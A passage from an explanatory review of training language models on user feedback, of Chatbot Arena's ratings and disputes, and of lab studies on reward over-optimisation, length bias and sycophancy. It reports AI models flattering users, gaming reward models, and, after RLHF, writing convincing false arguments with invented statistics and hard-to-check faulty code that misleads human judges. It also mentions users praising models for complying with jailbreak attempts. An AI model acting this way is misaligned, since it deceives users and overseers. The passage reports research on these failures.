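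The definition of feedback is broad enough to include adding a detail that the user forgot to mention. Automatic detection is also unreliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and tested GPT-4o mini on them. The model found 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 61 per cent of the messages it flagged actually contained it. GPT-4o may do better with different categories, but the shares in the table are best read as estimates.

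Praise is rare, and training on it can be risky because what it indicates varies between sites. Liu and colleagues also studied LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where visitors compare models. Many of the requests that led to praise there were attempts to get round a model's safety training, and users praised the model for complying. Training on that praise would partly reward harmful answers. In WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, the requests that led to praise were on average the best written.

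### When training on users' messages helped

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to requests that had drawn negative feedback. In one version it was given the request and the complaint, and in the other only the request. They then fine-tuned small models on 20,000 of these answers.

The effect of using the feedback depended on the test. Before training on data from WildChat, the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna scored 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. Its score rose to 6.38 after training on answers written from the request alone, and to 6.86 after training on answers that used the feedback. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it started at 26.0, rose to 28.0 without the feedback and fell to 23.4 with it. Simply training the model towards answers that users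 had praised and away from those they had criticised also lowered its WildBench score.

The researchers suggest that learning from complaints teaches a model to guess unspoken wishes, which can make its answers worse when the request already states exactly what the user wants. If one person asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan, a model trained to give the vegan recipe straight away will disappoint most of the other people who ask.

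Jin and colleagues reported better results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They had it rewrite its answers in response to users' complaints, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites. An AI judge, imitating individual users, compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model's win rate rose from 32.5 per cent before training to 52.0 per cent. A control version that rewrote answers without seeing the complaints reached 46.3 per cent, so the complaints accounted for less than a third of the gain. On two standard benchmarks, they added about one point or less.

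Filtering made a much larger difference. The researchers used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original, along with other poor examples. The user-based score rose by 23.4 points with filtering and by 2.5 points without it. Much of what counted as an improvement therefore depended on the reward model, which brings back the biases of whoever trained it.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports improvements from training on raw WildChat conversations. Its method resembles the one Cursor used to correct its coding agent, but it uses the user's follow-up message instead of a written hint. The trained models did better on standard benchmarks without losing other abilities, so noisy conversations may be usable if the method extracts more from each message than whether the response was good or bad.

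Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute some of the earlier disappointing results to the evaluations. They had a model insert errors into good answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by deleting the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts. They then asked the same model and a smaller one to improve the damaged answers, with and without simulated feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6 per cent of errors with feedback and 86.3 per cent without, while the smaller one fixed 77.9 per cent with feedback and 42.7 per cent without.

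Yet when an AI judge compared the larger model's two revisions, it chose the one written without feedback 37.8 per cent of the time and the one written with feedback 27.2 per cent, and called the rest ties. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6 per cent of the time. The researchers found that models were worse at judging corrections to errors they could not have fixed without help. An AI judge may therefore miss the corrections for which users' feedback is most valuable.

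The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Feedback raised the share of complaints that the larger model resolved from 70 to 89 per cent, but another AI model judged whether each complaint was resolved, and its judgments agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors). The study also tested revisions of single answers and did not train a model on them. It gives a good reason to doubt AI judges' verdicts on feedback, but it does not show that Vicuna's lower WildBench score was the judge's mistake. To check that, people with the expertise to assess the answers could compare the two trained versions on the same requests, without knowing which had learned from complaints.

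## Leaderboards and benchmarks compared with real use

Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models using votes from volunteers. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Companies, journalists and researchers treat the ranking as a standard measure of quality. The company that grew out of the project was first called LMArena and later Arena.

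### How votes become ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which also turns annotators' choices into reward scores, but it gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. On an Elo-style scale like the site's, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

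where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51 per cent. Several places on the leaderboard can therefore separate models that most people would find equally good.

The formula can rank two models that have never been compared directly if they share opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, warn that this can fail when the mix of requests changes. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9 to 43.5 per cent. A model that the site retired early keeps a rating based on the older mix, and its past results still affect the ratings of the models it was compared with. In a simulation with four models, removing one partway through such a shift changed the ranking.

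Chatbot Arena became popular partly because multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of how well models handle open-ended requests. Its visitors judge answers to requests they wrote, so they don't have to guess what a stranger wanted. But they vote for one of two answers, and RLHF trains a model to win almost exactly that kind of comparison. A developer can raise a model's rating with the same methods it uses to improve the product, and a high rating brings publicity. Singh and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

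The voters are not typical users either. According to Singh and colleagues, developers are overrepresented among them, which may lead to too many puzzles and mathematics problems. One released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited requests to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. Visitors who compare chatbots out of curiosity may never use the answer they vote for.

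### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. In its announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta advertised an LMArena leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but it was not the one people could download. The Decoder (2025) reported that the released model ranked 32nd after LMArena added it.

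Surge AI reports that the experimental version responded to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but did not answer the question. Surge AI sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in criticising a free alternative.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with many versions and had optimised the leaderboard version for chat. The article adds that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that the version's displayed name included the word "Experimental". Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied manipulating benchmark scores. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to change its policy.

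The 30-place difference exaggerates the difference in quality, because The Decoder found that many models had nearly the same score. Meta also did not explain in its statements how it trained the experimental version, so the case does not show the effect of preference training on its own. It does show that a company could advertise a rating that did not apply to the model it released. A developer who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have received a model that the same voters liked much less.

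### Publishing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues examined data on two million contests and 243 models, and found that companies were testing many unreleased model variants on the site. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. These counts are approximate because they identified each model's maker by asking the model. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

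A company could test several variants and release the one with the best score without publishing the others. This inflates ratings even when the variants are identical. Each measured score is the true score plus an error caused by the limited number of votes, and the highest score is likely to have a positive error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average. The best of 10 will score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20.

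To test this on the real leaderboard, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, but publishing only the higher score is misleading because chance can produce such differences. LMArena makes a stronger objection to the paper's simulation, pointing out that the size of the gain depends on a variance the researchers chose. In one place the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another it reports about 50 points from testing 20.

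LMArena estimates that picking the best of 50 tested models raises the score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. Luck alone would produce a similar gain. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

But a company's variants usually differ, and choosing the one that voters really do prefer gives a lasting advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues consider it unfair to companies that submit only one model, and they worry that the winning variant may suit the site's voters better than it suits other people. Both views can be true of the same variant. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's initial response avoided the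 question of unpublished scores, which would have helped outsiders judge how consistently a company builds good models.

The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many of these models as capacity allowed. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that many developers did not know they could submit several.

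### What Arena data is worth

Private tests also give companies data. A company that serves its model through its own API sees every request sent to it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20 per cent of the data from its model's contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all LMArena data and Google 19.2 per cent. LMArena accused them of undercounting open models, which it put at 40.9 per cent of contests instead of 8.8 per cent. Much of this dispute is about definitions, as the paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent for models that release only their weights, or 38.6 per cent together.

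Recent data from Chatbot Arena is useful because some requests recur. Of the requests that Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January 2025. To estimate the benefit of such data, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the site. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Chatbot Arena requests. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

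| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

After training on Arena data, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while its knowledge scores fell slightly. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 per cent correlation between Arena-Hard and LMArena's rankings, but a correlation across many models may not hold for one trained on Arena data.

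The conclusion that the gain was specific to Arena is also uncertain. MMLU measures knowledge, which a short round of fine-tuning is unlikely to add, so the model might still have improved at answering ordinary requests outside Arena without scoring higher on MMLU. Human votes on requests from a different chat product would be a better test. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it measures the value of the data and not of RLHF.

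### The rules after 2025

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records many changes since the dispute. In July 2025 the company began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often, and limited how many times a repeated request could count. In September it added a filter for voters with statistically unusual patterns. It also began marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after release.

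The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the Llama 4 problem more directly. A company that wants a public score shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena still lets companies test several variants privately and sends them the unpublished results. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule. New votes correct the part of a score that came from luck, but they do not remove the advantage of choosing from more variants. Arena has also sold evaluation services to AI laboratories since September 2025, which gives it a financial relationship with companies it ranks.

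### Adjusting for length and formatting

A separate problem is that voters may reward presentation over content. In August 2024, the site's researchers introduced style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. They added differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z contains the differences between their answers in length and formatting, and γ measures how much voters respond to each difference. The length term in z is a rescaled version of (length A − length B)/(length A + length B). A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

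Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, one unit of the rescaled length difference raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 per cent. The table shows how the adjustment changed some overall ranks. Models whose scores are too close to separate can share a rank.

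| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the adjustment, the first three models shared sixth place. Afterwards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 mini were 14 places apart. This helped explain why some users had found GPT-4o mini's rank surprisingly high and Claude's surprisingly low.

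Style control relies on correlations in the votes, so it can remove real differences in quality along with the effects of style. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the adjustment may then attribute some of the benefit of the reasoning to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the first results from SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that asks people to compare two answers during their ordinary chats. An answer won 67 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with careful thought, but warns that another factor could explain the pattern. When Chai delayed its chatbot's replies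 in a randomised test, conversations became shorter. Conversation length is a different outcome from the choice between two answers, but Chai's result is a good reason not to treat the association between loading time and preference as an effect of waiting.

Arena later extended style control to tone and emojis, which lowered the rank of the experimental Llama 4 Maverick. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. The Decoder reported that adjusting for length and formatting alone had moved the experimental Maverick only from second to fifth place. The released version ranked 32nd, so most of the gap between the two versions probably came from tone, content or something else that the first adjustment did not cover.

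### Whether style is superficial

Style control can make style seem like an error to remove. Critics of RLHF go further and call the method "just style transfer". In the strong version of this view, a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which tone and format to use. If so, a higher rating after preference training is weak evidence that a model has become more capable.

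In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert accepts that style accounts for much of what RLHF does, but argues that style matters. He says it is closely tied to information, and notes that retelling a known story can produce a bestselling book. He also thinks that making a model more enjoyable to use is a real benefit. In one example, he compares Tülu 3's explanations of RLHF before and after DPO. The two contain similar information, but the later one is longer and has numbered points and headings. A student might learn more from it, while an expert who wanted a one-line definition would find it tiresome.

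Some results are hard to explain as changes in style alone. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text, and Anthropic's programming models scored higher after RLHF. These gains may come from better use of abilities the models already had, which would still matter to users.

Lambert nevertheless criticizes what he calls chattiness, a mixture of length, heavy formatting and emojis. Around late 2023 and early 2024, many papers reported that small models trained on preferences could match or beat GPT-4 on automatic chat benchmarks, but few people used these models because they did not perform well in general use. Alibaba's Qwen team found that DPO improved its early models' results in human comparisons but lowered their benchmark scores. Lambert contrasts these cases with Starling Beta, which rose 10 places on Chatbot Arena after training with PPO.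 Its answers also became longer, but he thinks the added length helped readers.

The most serious problem is a style that hides mistakes from voters. Arena used AI agents with web search to check more than two million claims from its contests, and estimated that 87 per cent of those in ordinary text chats were true. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual than others. Voters generally favoured Anthropic's models, although OpenAI's newest models were more factual. A long answer can win the vote by looking thorough even if it contains more errors, which are hard to notice for a visitor who didn't already know the answer.

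Arena now offers an optional ranking in which factuality counts for 25 per cent. The factuality component penalises false claims but not answers that make no checkable claims, so human voters have to penalise unhelpful caution. The ranking also depends on how accurate the AI fact-checkers are.

Surge AI is harsher. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them, which is surprisingly high given that Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their crowdworkers only about 37 per cent of the time. It is difficult to tell whether most votes on the site are as unreliable without knowing how Surge AI chose its sample and treated ties.

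Lambert and the critics disagree partly about what a vote should measure. A clear layout makes an answer more useful if it helps people find what they need, but not if it makes them trust a wrong number. Votes can't separate these two effects, but researchers could by giving people the same facts in different styles and checking what they understood or whether they completed a task.

### Benchmarks for reward models and AI judges

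Developers cannot wait for thousands of human votes after every training run, so they use reward models and AI judges instead. LMArena introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations in October 2024 to test these substitutes. A full training run against a reward model can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, so developers want to know beforehand whether it will produce a good policy.

Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons does not by itself show how well a reward model will work in training. The reward model behind Meta's AdLlama was right only slightly more often than chance, yet the policy trained on it probably increased clicks. P[Love] predicted heart reactions well, but the policy trained on it said goodbye needlessly. A benchmark therefore also has to test the trained policy, because a fixed test may contain none of the answers that the policy will learn to exploit. Benchmark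 results can also go out of date quickly, as the reward models for Meta's AI characters did.

Many papers on new preference-training methods rely on AI judges to show improvement. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared these judges' preferences with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that the preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A method can therefore appear better because it produces answers the judge prefers, without making the model more accurate or safer.

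Lambert writes that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, resisted this incentive. For the final version, they chose a candidate with better results in mathematics, coding and reasoning over those that AI judges scored highest on chat.

### When scores predict what users will do

Public leaderboards have moved closer to ordinary use. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10 per cent of its chats with a single model into comparisons of two models, and since May these votes have counted towards the rankings. The requests in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena now adjusts for two new biases that the change introduced. People favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one already in the conversation had an advantage.

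Agent Arena, which the company launched in June 2026, ranks models partly on users' behaviour during longer tasks, such as whether they download a file, try again or express disapproval. Behaviour is not automatically a better measure than votes. Until September 2026, one of Agent Arena's scores measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Models therefore had more chances to do well if they made more mistakes, and earned no credit for getting everything right the first time. Arena now judges every turn it can assess.

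Even an accurate public rating may not predict how well a model will work in a particular product. On Scale AI's leaderboard, versions of Claude with extended reasoning did better on difficult requests but had no consistent advantage overall, because most requests were easy. A law firm and a social app could test the same two models and reasonably prefer different ones.

The offline scores that came closest to live results measured a specific behaviour in the product where developers planned to use the model. Meta's P[Love] scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in hearts, and OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5 was also close to live results. Such agreement may not last, since OpenAI's offline and live results on self-harm later diverged.

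A company could check whether a public leaderboard is useful for its own product by comparing the leaderboard's ratings of models it has already tested on live users with the results of those tests. It would have to repeat the comparison as models and users change.

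## Laboratory experiments and theory on why the gains break down

Laboratory researchers can choose tasks with known answers or invent the preferences themselves, so they can see when the reward keeps rising but the answers stop improving. They can also change one part of the training at a time to find out why.

### How much optimisation is too much

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model and whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and optimised a policy against each proxy. The gold model could then score the policy's answers at every stage of optimisation, which would have been far too expensive with human judges.

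The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe this, the researchers measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors take over.

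In best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of candidates. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show what the formula implies.

| Candidates per prompt | KL divergence | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

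The true gain peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero, at d = α/2β = 2, or about 150 candidates. A developer who continued to 60,000 candidates would see the proxy score rise throughout but end up with answers about as good as the best of four. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, training should stop at a d of about 4.5, where the true gain is 1.8.

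Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times in training did not.

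Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then raises the true score by half as much as the proxy score, and more selection never makes the answers worse. The true score can fall only if its relationship to the proxy changes as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better, which would keep rewarding extra length after it stopped helping.

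The gold reward model is only a model, and these experiments leave out the difference between what people choose and what they want. The proxies and the gold model may also share some errors because they all derive from GPT-3, in which case the experiments would understate the problem.

DPO still over-optimises even though it dispenses with the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

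Both papers studied models that are now old. The closest evidence from a newer system is version 12 of Meta's character model, which was rated much better by the reward model but not by users. This fits a policy past its peak, but it is an inference, because Meta had no gold score and one release is not enough to show a curve. The formula may also help explain why Chai's chatbot showed no obvious breakdown in its live test. Choosing the best of four replies moves the policy by a KL divergence of only 0.64, which leaves little room to exploit the reward model.

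### When the KL penalty fails

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely. They modeled the learned reward as an answer's true value plus an error, and asked how often very large errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, so extreme errors are more common than in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal.

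Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of worthless answer by 1,000 points, and the starting policy gives such an answer once in 10,000 replies. If training raises this to once in 100, the average reward goes up by almost 10, while the policy gives the same answers as before 99 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.04, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.004. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 1,000 would have a probability of around e^(−500,000). Raising the frequency of such answers to once in 100 would then mean a KL divergence of about 5,000 and a penalty of about 500, far more than the gain in reward.

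Kwa and colleagues showed that when the reward is heavy-tailed, there are always policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed but true quality is not, such a policy can be no better than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty leads to better answers. The researchers concede that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

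They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for text that the larger model would score too highly. A policy that used the best example they found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. These reward models therefore did not seem to pose the danger that the theorem describes. The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them.

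This explanation is not necessary for any of the failures in live products, and it cannot account for at least one of them. Meta's heart-based reward was a probability between 0 and 1, so its error on a goodbye could not exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents the problem they describe, but it does not prevent ordinary reward hacking.

### Rewards for longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped answers by length and compared rewards within each group.

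They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a target length. AI judges then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
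| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length formula did as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. AI judges may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight answers won only 48 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones the formula produced. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by adding description.

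Each of several methods for limiting answer length during PPO shortened the answers in at least one setting. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the AI judges rated the result about equal to ordinary PPO, with a win rate of 49 per cent. On the other two datasets, every method that trained successfully lost to ordinary PPO, with win rates between 41 and 46 per cent. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward often stopped the model from learning.

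Changing the reward model's data had more varied effects. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that long answers did not win more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, which suggests the model had learned little besides length. A form of data augmentation worked better, reducing the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35 while slightly raising accuracy.

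These experiments used 2023 models, but users on Scale AI's leaderboard still favoured much longer answers in 2025. The same mechanism probably produced the overlong ads from Meta's advertising tool, and perhaps the excessive comments in GitHub's code completions. This is conjecture, because neither company reported how its reward varied with length. Preference training does not always lengthen replies, since Meta's heart-based reward left the average reply about as long as before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, presumably because the policy exploited other errors instead.

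### Rewards for agreeing with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer before the assistant answered, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

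To see whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early assistant. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

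An effect of that size can still change a model's behaviour substantially. If people choose the agreeable answer 56 per cent of the time when all else is equal, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward advantage of log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. At the theoretical optimum of RLHF, that advantage multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.24/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 11-fold, so a model that used to agree 10 per cent of the time would agree about 55 per cent of the time. A large penalty for falsehood in the same reward could cancel this, so the outcome depends on how that penalty compares with the advantage for agreeing when the user is wrong.

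Sharma and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether training against a reward model makes a language model more sycophantic. They studied the reward model used for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on judgements from both people and an AI model. During reinforcement learning, the language model gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated users' mistakes more often. But using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

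The reward model had most trouble with convincing falsehoods. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared truthful answers with a persuasive one that agreed with the user. The reward model preferred the persuasive answer to a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the persuasive answer 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

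The size of the reward model's contribution is clearest in a test where researchers told a model to be sycophantic. They sampled 4,096 of its answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and had the reward model pick one. About 75 per cent of its picks were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have picked a sycophantic answer only about 25 per cent of the time, when no truthful answer was available. Simply adding an exchange in which the user asked for the truth made the reward model less sycophantic and closed part of this gap.

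Two papers from 2026 question how much human preferences contribute to sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including data from Anthropic's early assistant, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often arose where agreeing was right. The earlier analysis measured agreement with the user in general, so it may have counted some justified agreement as sycophancy.

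*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored public training data for sycophancy using a pattern in the models' internal activity. Some supervised fine-tuning datasets scored higher than preference-training data. For example, a set of school mathematics solutions scored 0.072, while one preference dataset scored 0.024. The high score for mathematics solutions is odd, and the measure may partly reflect an eager tone rather than agreement with a mistaken user.

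These results fit OpenAI's suggestion that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings amplified the sycophancy of April 2025, but they do not confirm it. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers judged answers to somebody else's misconception, whereas people who rate their own conversations are judging whether the chatbot should have agreed with them, and may well prefer agreement more strongly. OpenAI later reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 by penalizing it in the reward, which suggests that a direct penalty can reduce sycophancy whatever its cause.

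### Wrong answers that people approved

A reward model's errors matter less if people can recognise the bad answers that result. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. On two tasks with known correct answers, they had people judge a model's output from before and after RLHF without telling them which version had produced it.

In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct decisions. Each task used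 250 problems.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check code with a few simple tests.

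| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The judges approved more of the outputs after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate than before. With the specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. Depending on the task, between 71 and 90 per cent of judges made more errors after RLHF, so a few people did not cause the result. The judges did not become careless either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs produced after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote a few more tests.

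Wen and colleagues found that before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence included plausible statistics. Wrong programs became more complicated and had fewer separate functions, so judges could not follow the logic and relied on running tests. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, and judges easily found its error.

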